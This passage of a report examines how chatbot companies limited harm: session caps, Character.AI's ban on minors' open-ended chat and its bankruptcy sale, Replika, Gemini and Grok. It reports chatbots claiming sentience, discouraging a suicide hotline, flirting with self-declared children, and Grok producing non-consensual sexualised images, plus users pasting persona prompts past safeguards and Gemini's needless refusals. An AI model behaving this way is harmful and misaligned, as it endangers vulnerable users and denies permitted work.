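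The researchers also linked each teen account to a parent's account to check whether OpenAI would alert parents, a safeguard that could in principle work across sessions. The Irish parent received two alerts and the British parent one, all about suicide and self-harm, while the American and Canadian parents received none. In a separate test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that explicit discussion of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. According to Brinsa, the institute's testers received alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. This may be because the system needs evidence from several conversations, which would leave new users without this protection during their first ones.

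### Harm spread over many sessions

The excerpts in *DelusionEval* came from a larger collection of real chats, which Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The collection has 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, from 19 users who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient. It labelled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming sentience. The researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand and found moderate agreement.

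The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the average was 82 because a few conversations were very long. The first ten messages of every conversation, about five turns, total at most 47,610, or 12% of all messages. So if all 19 users had stopped at a five-turn cap, at least 88% of the messages would not have been written.

A turn cap seems unlikely to have stopped these users from messaging. Fourteen of them shared between 50 and 984 conversations each, and the dated logs cover periods of nearly a year to almost three years. One user's longest conversation, with 5,067 messages, came near the beginning of a history of 323 conversations, and the user kept returning to the chatbot after it ended. Moore and colleagues also note that many participants went through repeated crises while messaging.

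The heaviest user exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 100 turns a day. Under a five-turn cap, that would have taken about 20 sessions a day. A daily limit of 50 turns, like the one Microsoft introduced alongside its first session cap, would have cut this user's total by about half, even if they started a new session each time they reached the session cap. For people who use a chatbot this much, limiting total use may prevent more failures than limiting session length, especially if the failure rate is high from the first turn.

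A session cap may do better than these totals suggest. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. If such messages cause people to stay, a cap that prevents a declaration of love at turn 15 also removes part of the user's reason for wanting the next hundred turns. The calculation for restarting users, in which they always want 50 turns, would then underestimate the cap's benefit. But the link is a correlation, and people who were already going to talk for hours may be more likely to express love.

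### What users carry into the next session

Some users in the chat logs worked hard to undo resets. One, who engaged in sexual roleplay with a chatbot, asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the product's safeguards. It wrote one describing a character who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this text into several new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Another user invented a ritual greeting to check that each session contained the same chatbot.

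Moore and colleagues found verbal or behavioural rituals in six of the 19 logs, though not all of the rituals served this purpose. A pasted description is much shorter than the conversation it replaces, so it may restore only part of the old behaviour. It can also have a stronger effect than an average stretch of that conversation, because the user keeps the wording that works. A company could find out where such sessions belong in the table by collecting the messages that users paste at the start of new chats and measuring the failure rate over the next five turns.

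Cross-session memory can carry some of an earlier conversation into a new session without any effort by the user, even for users who would never think of pasting it in. Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* reports that when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay, pointed out that it did not restrict long-term memory by default. Parents can manage a teenager's saved memories after linking their accounts, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. If they have not done this, the chatbot could start every session with saved memories from earlier ones.

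Turning memory off is not always safer, because memory can carry warnings as well as bad habits. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, give the model information about signs of danger in earlier conversations. A company could keep that information and discard the rest, including pet names, invented theories and the character the chatbot had been playing. It can test whether this lowers the rate in later sessions from the illustrative 6% to 2% or less by replaying the same opening messages with different memories.

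Resets may also cause harm. Many of the users believed that their chatbot was a unique, conscious being, and the fear that someone would erase it appears throughout the logs. The researchers thought this fear fed delusions about the companies that make chatbots. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against AI and that its employees had to die. If a cap cleared the conversation every five turns, such a person could see each reset as further proof of this. The sums above leave out this risk because f(t) counts only what the chatbot writes. A company could reduce the risk by introducing the cap gradually, explaining beforehand what a reset does, and watching for distress in the first messages of new sessions.

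## Closing open-ended chat to one group: Character.AI and minors

In November 2025, Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chat, which is free conversation with a character, with no set task or end. Adults kept access. The ban was stricter than a turn cap, which still lets users start another conversation. The company had spent the previous year trying milder measures on its younger users.

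### From the first lawsuit to the ban

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. The suit was the first of its kind and also named Google and Character.AI's two founders (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). Garcia alleged that the characters' conversations with her son amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his death. The conversations had gone on for months, so limiting the length of each one might have done little to stop them.

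Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024 over harm to children aged 11 and 17. Their suit alleges that a chatbot told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

That month Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18, which it described as more conservative about romance and other sensitive subjects. It added filters on teenagers' messages and the characters' replies, and a notice after an hour on the platform. It also stopped minors from editing a character's replies. Editing had made characters easy to steer, because an edited reply stays in the context as an example for the next one. In March 2025 the company began sending weekly emails to parents if their teenager had invited them.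 The emails listed the teenager's daily time on the platform and favourite characters, but included nothing from the chats.

Only the new model, the filters and the end of editing could change what a character wrote. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the campaign group ParentsTogether Action tested the result by having researchers pose as 12- to 15-year-olds on children's accounts. They logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, or about one every four and a half minutes. Nearly 300 involved adult characters who pursued romance or simulated sex with the supposed child, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots*.

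Because the accounts listed children's ages, the replies should have come from the model that Character.AI had built for minors. The test is good evidence that this model was not enough. It can't show whether the model helped, since nobody had run the same test before December 2024. The researchers were also looking for harm, so an ordinary teenager would not have had harmful interactions at the rate they found, one every four and a half minutes.

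On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. (Kentucky's later complaint gives the date as 24 November.) Until then it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. This gave users some time to adjust, though less than four weeks. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Fortune that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people emotionally dependent on the characters.

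The company replaced chat for teenagers with ways to make videos, streams and stories with the characters. In Stories, a user picks characters, a genre and a premise, then chooses between options as the plot unfolds. The model still writes the text, but a user who mostly picks from a menu has fewer chances to steer it or confide in it than one who can type anything. The restriction is weakest at the premise, which users can write themselves.

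### What the ban implied about the characters

A company might close chat to minors because its characters still give them harmful replies too often, or because it believes that long, free conversation with an invented companion is bad for teenagers even if every reply is acceptable. Character.AI's announcement mentioned both concerns, citing regulators' questions about the content teenagers might encounter and about how open-ended chat might affect them even if the content controls worked perfectly.

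The second concern is that an always attentive, always available character can take up a 14-year-old's evenings even when it works as its makers intended. Retraining the model to avoid harmful replies would not solve that problem, but closing the chat would solve it for anyone the company correctly identified as a minor.

Some replies that raise the first concern are harmful largely because of the user's age. A flirtatious reply may be acceptable to an adult who asked for it and seriously harmful to a child, so an age limit is an appropriate remedy for replies of this sort. Other replies are dangerous at any age. After Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism found characters devoted to suicide. One responded as if offended when a tester wanted help from humans, and discouraged the tester from contacting a suicide hotline. The same reply could harm an adult in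 crisis.

Closing open-ended chat to minors also doesn't protect adults from characters that claim false professional credentials. Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action on 1 May 2026, five months after the ban, alleging that a character had presented itself as a licensed doctor.

About 90% of Character.AI's US accounts belonged to declared adults, so the ban did not cover most of the people who could suffer harms of this kind. Jain made a broader version of the same objection, saying that the company had not changed the design features that encourage emotional dependence in both adults and children. In 2026 the company outlined separate measures for all users, which would direct people who express suicidal thoughts to support and monitor conversations more closely, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

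Meanwhile the company was changing the models behind its characters for financial reasons. Colin Adams, the chief executive, told the bankruptcy court that the company had saved money by post-training open-weight models instead of developing its own. Futurism dates the start of this shift to the company's multibillion-dollar deal with Google in 2024. So the model an adult talks to in late 2026 may be quite different from the one that worried regulators a year earlier, and may be safer or less safe.

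The company can no longer learn from ordinary use how its model behaves with minors, except from conversations with teenagers it has mistaken for adults. An owner who wanted to reopen chat to 16-year-olds would first have to test the current model with simulated teenagers, because neither old complaints nor a year without new ones would be a reliable guide.

### Working out who is under 18

Before the ban, Character.AI relied mainly on the birth date that each user typed in. The new age-assurance system used a model built by the company to estimate from a person's activity whether a self-declared adult really was one, and combined this estimate with information from outside services. An adult wrongly classified as a minor could appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company, by submitting a selfie or, if that failed, an official identity document.

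Software that estimates age from a face is usually off by a few years, so it can separate most 12-year-olds from most 30-year-olds, but not 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. Estimates based on behaviour have the same problem, and can also misclassify adults who enjoy characters from children's cartoons as minors.

The company's announcement gave no error rates, so the figures here are invented to illustrate the choice it faced. Suppose a million accounts list an adult's birth date, and 100,000 of them belong to minors.

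| Setting (illustrative rates) | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults' share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: flags 80% of minors and 5% of adults | 80,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 36% |
| Strict: flags 95% of minors and 20% of adults | 95,000 | 5,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

The strict setting finds 15,000 more minors and requires another 135,000 adults to prove their age. Adults outnumber minors nine to one among these accounts, so even a small error rate for adults affects many people.

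Finding a minor does not settle the matter, because the minor can try again with a new account, an older sibling's face or a borrowed document. If the system flags a share s of these minors, and a share e of those flagged get back in, the share who still have open-ended chat is

1 − s × (1 − e)

If the company uses the lenient setting and a quarter of flagged minors get back in, 40% of minors still have access. Switching to the strict setting reduces this to 29%. Keeping the lenient setting but cutting the share of flagged minors who get back in to 5% reduces it to 24%, without flagging any more adults. On these figures, the company would do better to make evasion harder than to adopt the strict setting.

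There are no real figures for how many minors evade the ban. In a notice to the bankruptcy court in October 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general said that the ban covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it does not cover Stories. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises the notice, does not estimate how many minors get through. The states also argue that minors used the service widely from 2022 to 2025 without adequate age checks, which probably left many of them recorded as adults.

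If the age system misses a minor, that user's protection depends on how the character responds to signs of youth. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism tested a character modelled on Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. The adult reporter told it she was a child, and it kept flirting with her, according to Nolan. The company later removed the character, but that did not change how the model would play other characters in future. The ban does not fix this fault either, because it works on accounts. A company can test for the fault cheaply by mentioning a young age partway through conversations on adult accounts and recording whether the character changes its behaviour and whether the age system reacts.

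A more disturbing exchange became public through the bankruptcy case. According to Brinsa, a researcher posing as a 12-year-old chatted with a character called Kai, who gave his age as 21. When a filter blocked a message during a sexual exchange, Kai tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, saying "no one can see us", although they were already in one. The filter had blocked a message but did not stop the character from continuing the scenario, as had happened when Bing Chat's filter deleted the chatbot's list of destructive acts.

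The filing that quotes this exchange appeared in autumn 2026, but the date of the test itself has not been established. The ParentsTogether Action researchers had posed as children of that age by September 2025, so the exchange may come from their work or from a similar test in the same period. In that case, it would help explain why the company imposed the ban. It would be evidence that the ban failed only if the conversation took place after 25 November 2025.

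### Settlements and state lawsuits

Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia's ended in a settlement and dismissal in October, as *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) notes. A federal judge had allowed most of her case to proceed in May 2025, and a trial might have brought out internal records of how often the characters wrote such things and what the company knew. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the characters had caused her son's death.

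Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, becoming the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General acknowledged that the company had ended open-ended chat for minors, but wrote that this "was not a complete ban". The Attorney General also accused the company of having no effective way to keep out children under 13, and of lacking parental controls and adequate content filters. Kentucky asked for an injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits.

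A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to Character.AI and other companies to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. An age limit could not meet that demand, because it concerned what chatbots write to users of any age.

### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban took effect. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

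The causes of Character.AI's bankruptcy reported from the court filings do not include the ban on open-ended chat for minors, even though it took the main product away from a devoted group of users. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, writes that the company attributed part of its trouble to legal costs and described the business as unsustainable even without them.

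The company's accounts support this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from Adams's declaration that the news site 404 Media reported. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It was therefore losing millions of dollars a month on computing alone before the ban.

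By August 2026 Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. If minors had brought in a tenth of its peak revenue, in line with their share of accounts, losing that revenue would have cost about half a million dollars a month. Minors may have used the service more than adults did, or paid less, so the loss could have been much larger or smaller. The company also saved some computing costs by no longer serving them. The ban may have made its finances a little worse, but with losses this large it would have been in trouble anyway.

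### Whether the limit survives a sale

The states' notice of 14 October listed nine conditions for any sale. The states wanted the buyer to check ages by some means other than a typed birth date, restrict minors' open-ended chats, and remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before a sale, and they wanted limits on training models with users' chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the states made these demands because the restrictions on minors were voluntary and a future owner could reverse them.

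Lifting the ban would take only a change to the account system. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that the company's draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions three weeks after the notice.

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as its opening bidder, with a bid of $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the agreement did not require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections. The coalition, which had grown to 42 attorneys general, objected. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belonged to declared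 minors. The states also argued that the company could not transfer the platform without the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require.

The judge required the company to identify the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, before letting the auction go ahead. Smirks and Pangs won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end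 of the month.

The company now says that it will not transfer under-18s' accounts, or data associated with them, to the buyer. This meets one of the states' main objections, but it depends on the same judgement about age as the ban. If a 15-year-old registered as a 20-year-old, the account and its chats will transfer unless the company has since identified the user as a minor. In its announcement, the company also says that the buyer is committed to high safety standards, but it does not mention open-ended chat.

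The sale includes the AI models, and excluding minors' accounts does not remove what the models may have learned from them. Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains models on users' interactions, and Kentucky alleges that these included minors' emotional disclosures. Jones argues that deleting the chats would not prove that they were gone from the models, and points to two cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them. The cases concerned a weight-loss app for children and a photo app that collected biometric data. Neither involved a language model, and it is uncertain whether an order on this scale would be practical, especially where the company adapted a model that someone else had trained. The states have asked the court to exclude models trained on the most sensitive data.

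### Arguments for and against excluding minors

The best argument for the ban is that Character.AI had already tried milder measures. It had given minors their own model, filtered their chats, interrupted them after an hour and informed their parents, yet researchers using children's accounts still encountered sexual and violent material within minutes. If the company had kept adjusting the model while teenagers used it, each failed adjustment would have put them at risk, and the worst outcome in the lawsuits was a child's death.

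Child-safety advocates praised the restriction for these reasons, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) also reported immediate doubts about age verification. ParentsTogether Action and its partner, the Heat Initiative, had wanted platforms to admit only verified adults.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes both blanket bans and compulsory age checks. It argues that a service can keep minors out only by checking everyone's age, so adults have to hand over a face scan or a document to use something they have every right to use. That creates a new store of sensitive data and ends anonymous use. ITIF has proposed that parents instead mark a device or account as a child's and that apps respond to the mark, so adults would not have to prove their age.

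Character.AI's system avoids part of this problem because it requires a selfie or document only from users it flags as possible minors. In the lenient setting above, 95% of adults would never see a request. The objection is still serious for the other 5%, and the bankruptcy has strengthened it. Some of the most intimate records that users gave Character.AI are now part of a sale they did not foresee, and people may reasonably hesitate to give such a company a passport scan too. ITIF's alternative protects only children whose parents set the mark, and the children most attached to a chatbot may not have parents who know about it.

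The objection to blanket bans is that they treat a 17-year-old who writes comic stories with a character the same as a 13-year-old who is in love with one. How strong this objection is depends on how teenagers use chatbots. ParentsTogether Action itself reports that 72% of American teenagers have tried an AI chatbot and that over half use one several times a month, so most use plainly does not end in disaster.

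To study more troubled use, Matt Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University analysed 318 posts in Character.AI's Reddit community by people who gave their ages as 13 to 17. Many had started using the characters for emotional support or creative play. Some described losing sleep, falling behind at school, and quitting only to return. Those who stopped often did so after recognising the harm or becoming busier offline, and some left when the platform became more restrictive.

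This gives the ban some support, because it suggests that a restriction can help a teenager who already wants to leave. It also weakens the distinction between creative and dependent use, since creative use sometimes became dependent. But the forum posts probably overrepresent teenagers with a problem, because those who stopped easily had little reason to write about it. The posts also concern earlier, smaller restrictions that still let users chat.

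### Measuring harm and migration

There appears to be no published measurement of whether teenagers have come to less harm since 25 November 2025, or of how many moved to another app. Both matter, because the ban reduces the harm that chatbots do to teenagers only if whatever replaces Character.AI is better. Suppose a share m of the hours that teenagers used to spend chatting there moves to other chatbots. If harmful replies per hour were r on Character.AI and are r′ elsewhere, the number of harmful replies that these teenagers receive is now

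m × (r′ / r)

times what it was before. If 70% of the hours move to apps that are half as harmful, 35% of the harmful replies remain. If the same hours move to apps that are twice as harmful, the total rises by 40%. Small apps with few safeguards are easy to build on open-weight models, so the second case is possible. The calculation counts only harmful replies. If the main damage comes from lost sleep and time away from friends, m alone matters, and even a move to a perfectly polite chatbot would be a poor result.

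The ban's fixed date and age limit would make a fairly good natural experiment. Researchers could survey 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds who had used the characters, and compare how each group changed:

effect = (change among 17-year-olds) − (change among 19-year-olds)

Subtracting the older group's change from the younger group's removes the effect of whatever affected both groups that winter, such as exams or a popular new app. The survey could ask about sleep, self-harm and time on every chatbot, so it would also show whether users moved to other chatbots. If 40% of the 17-year-olds still had open-ended chat because they had evaded the age checks, the average effect would be only 60% of the effect on those who lost it, and researchers would need to correct for this. Such a survey would be difficult now because few people accurately remember their habits from October 2025. Character.AI could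 have surveyed a sample of users at little cost before it announced the ban. Its records of who used the characters, and for how long, will pass to the buyer without the minors' accounts, so the best remaining evidence may soon be harder to obtain.

### Meta's halt

Meta's characters for teenagers on Instagram, Facebook and its other apps caused a similar dispute. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal documents suggesting that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. If the guidelines did permit such replies, the chatbot was behaving as specified, and the first remedy was to change the guidelines. Character.AI's characters, by contrast, wrote things to minors that the company's own filters and teen model were meant to prevent.

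In October 2025 Meta announced controls, planned for release early the next year, that would let parents block all or particular AI characters and see summaries of the topics their teenagers discussed. In January 2026 it decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version with the controls was ready. The suspension covered accounts with a teenager's birth date and accounts that Meta's software flagged as probably belonging to teenagers, so it had the same misclassification problem as Character.AI's ban.

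The halt was easier for Meta because the characters were a minor feature of its apps. It was also less complete, since teenagers kept Meta's general assistant, with protections for their age, and could still have open-ended conversations with it about loneliness or love. *The Assistant Axis* found that such conversations drew models out of character. Without named characters, teenagers are no longer invited to treat a chatbot as a boyfriend. That invitation may be most of the problem for many of them, but a teenager who wants a companion can still ask the assistant to act as one.

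Meta also said from the start that its halt would end when parental controls arrived, while Character.AI did not say at the start what would end its restriction. Meta's controls let a parent see that a child has been discussing relationships with a character and block that character. They do not make the character any less likely to flirt, so before reopening the feature Meta would also need to test the new characters' replies on accounts with teenagers' ages.

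## Withdrawing one ability: Replika, Gemini and Grok

Meta suspended a whole set of characters for teenagers. A company can also withdraw a single ability and leave the rest of the chatbot running. Replika did this with sexual role-play in 2023, Google with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024, and xAI with Grok's edits of real people's photos in 2026. A narrow withdrawal has little effect on people who use the chatbot for other things, but the company may overlook another way to use the same ability.

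### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika, made by Luka, gives each user an AI companion that can act as a friend, partner or spouse. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Paying subscribers could also engage in sexual role-play.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika had 20 days to meet the authority's requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, without warning. Companions that used to take part in sexual conversations now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject".

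The complaint concerned minors in one country, but Replika removed the feature for adults everywhere as well. Character.AI later closed open-ended chat to minors only. Adults kept their access, but the restriction relied on telling minors from adults, whereas Replika's approach protected minors even if the age checks failed.

The date when Replika began removing erotic role-play is uncertain. *Replika your money or your wife*, a blog post by giovanh (2023), describes features breaking in January as Replika began to filter conversations, and quotes its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, writing on 12 February that the filters were "here to stay". Free users, who had never had access to erotic role-play, also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Some users posted about getting around the filters.

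On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February go back to their original companions, with erotic role-play restored. The earlier change had upset users, and Kuyda said the only way to make up for their loss was to return their partners "exactly the way they were". The date a person joined doesn't show their age, so only the stronger age checks could address the Italian complaint.

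### How users reacted to the changed companion

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, written in January and February 2023 by 3,784 users. They used language models to classify each post's tone and emotion, then compared posts from before and after 3 February.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
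| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold while total posts rose fourfold, so the negative share grew from about 25% to 38%. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the season and updates in general are unlikely explanations.

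Software can misread a post's emotion, so two of the researchers read 100 of the posts it had labelled as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, and 60 linked it to changes in the companion, including 40 that described losing the companion altogether. Forum moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

Replika's forum, like Character.AI's, probably overrepresented users with a problem, so these figures don't show what share of all users suffered. The Italian order came on the date that divides the two periods, so some posts may have been reactions to that news. But if filtering had already begun in January, the comparison understates the effect, because some of the "before" posts came from users who had already noticed a change.

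Surveys by the same researchers help explain why users reacted so strongly. In one, 101 Replika users rated their relationship with the companion as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but less close than that with a close family member. In another, 120 users expected to mourn the companion more than a favourite app, car or brand, but less than a pet.

The Reddit data end before the restoration in March, so the researchers ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps to test whether restoring the original version helps. Each participant imagined that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. Participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn the original companion.

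| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When a companion had turned cold, the option to go back reduced mourning by about 12 points, but mourning remained far higher than for an unchanged companion. The option also increased mourning among people whose companion had not changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made them wonder whether the update had altered something. The experiment shows what people expect to feel about an invented update. Most participants saw their companion as a friend, so it is weaker evidence of how someone feels after losing a sexual partner of several years.

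Retraining or replacing a model to fix a fault may cause users some of the same distress as removing a feature. In a further experiment with 302 people, imagining a companion with better language skills raised mourning from 13.9 to 21.4. Imagining one that could love hundreds of other users at once raised it to 40.0, although participants agreed that this version was technically more capable.

Users' reactions may also depend on whom they blame. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who separate the companion from the platform that runs it and may see the companion as intact but held back by the company. They are roughly right if only a filter has changed. Replika had the companion deliver the refusal in its own words, so users could easily take it as rejection by the companion, and users did describe "sexual rejection". A notice from the company, outside the conversation, might have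 hurt less.

### Google pauses Gemini's images of people

Google added a new image generator to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) recounts that users soon complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to draw white people. Google responded on 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. It turned off images of people for all users but kept other subjects available.

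The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as historical scenes. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

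The pause stopped the inaccurate pictures at once, but it made the unwarranted refusals worse. Someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples of a request that should work, might have been refused before the pause and was certain to be refused during it. This mattered little for a few weeks, since few people urgently need such a picture, but it meant the pause could only be temporary.

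Raghavan blamed the tuning of the Gemini feature, which Google had built on the image model Imagen 2. He did not say whether the tuning had changed the model's weights or only the app's instructions. If it had changed the weights, other products using the same weights could share the fault.

He promised significant improvement and "extensive testing" before the feature came back, but gave no measure of success. Google began restoring images of people in late August 2024, first to paying subscribers, using a newer model, Imagen 3. A year later it launched another model for creating and editing images. *Tips for getting the best image generation and editing* (Raisinghani, 2025) describes that model as better at keeping a character consistent across pictures.

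Gemini's ability to draw people returned with a changed model. That is better than switching the old one back on, but a company can repeat the same tuning mistake in a new model. Google could have tested both models on a fixed set of requests, some calling for variety and others specifying a person or a historical period. Publishing each model's rates of wrong pictures and needless refusals would have shown whether Google had fixed both faults.

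### xAI narrows Grok's image editing

In late 2025 X, Elon Musk's social network, began letting people use Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to edit pictures posted there. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, describes how users produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

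On 9 January 2026, xAI took the first of two steps to restrict Grok, limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). This made users easier to identify but did not change what Grok would produce for subscribers.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account, which replies to users in public posts, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to paying subscribers too. According to the German broadcaster DW, X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through the Grok account or "Grok in X", but only in places where such pictures are illegal.

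Both measures applied to X. Grok also has its own app and website, and WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that several tests, including WIRED's, still produced "undress" images there after the announcement.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexualised versions. The Independent reports that they ran the test on 14–16 January and again on 27–28 January. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, while OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused comparable requests.

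Grok often produced images even after being told about the harm. dev.ua reports that in the first round it did so in 31 cases after a warning that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 after the reporter said the images would be used to humiliate them.

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds, but with so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. Even at the lower rate, Grok could still do what X had restricted when asked in a private chat.

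By contrast, Reuters found that the public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualised images, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The block there may have been incomplete, since Particle.news also cites observations by the news site MediaNama that the account kept undressing women in photos from some paying users.

### What regulators required of Grok

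Soon after X announced the curbs, Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, called the announcement "a welcome development".

Ofcom had opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but its powers did not cover every version of Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the law covers images that users share or find through search, and services that publish pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person in a private conversation can fall outside it. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which X's measures had also left open.

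Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, records that the case is still open and now focuses on X's duties about illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar inquiry on 26 January, but the inquiry had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports to the Commission had assessed Grok. A company that leaves a chatbot out of its risk reports is unlikely to have listed the ways users can reach each of the chatbot's abilities.

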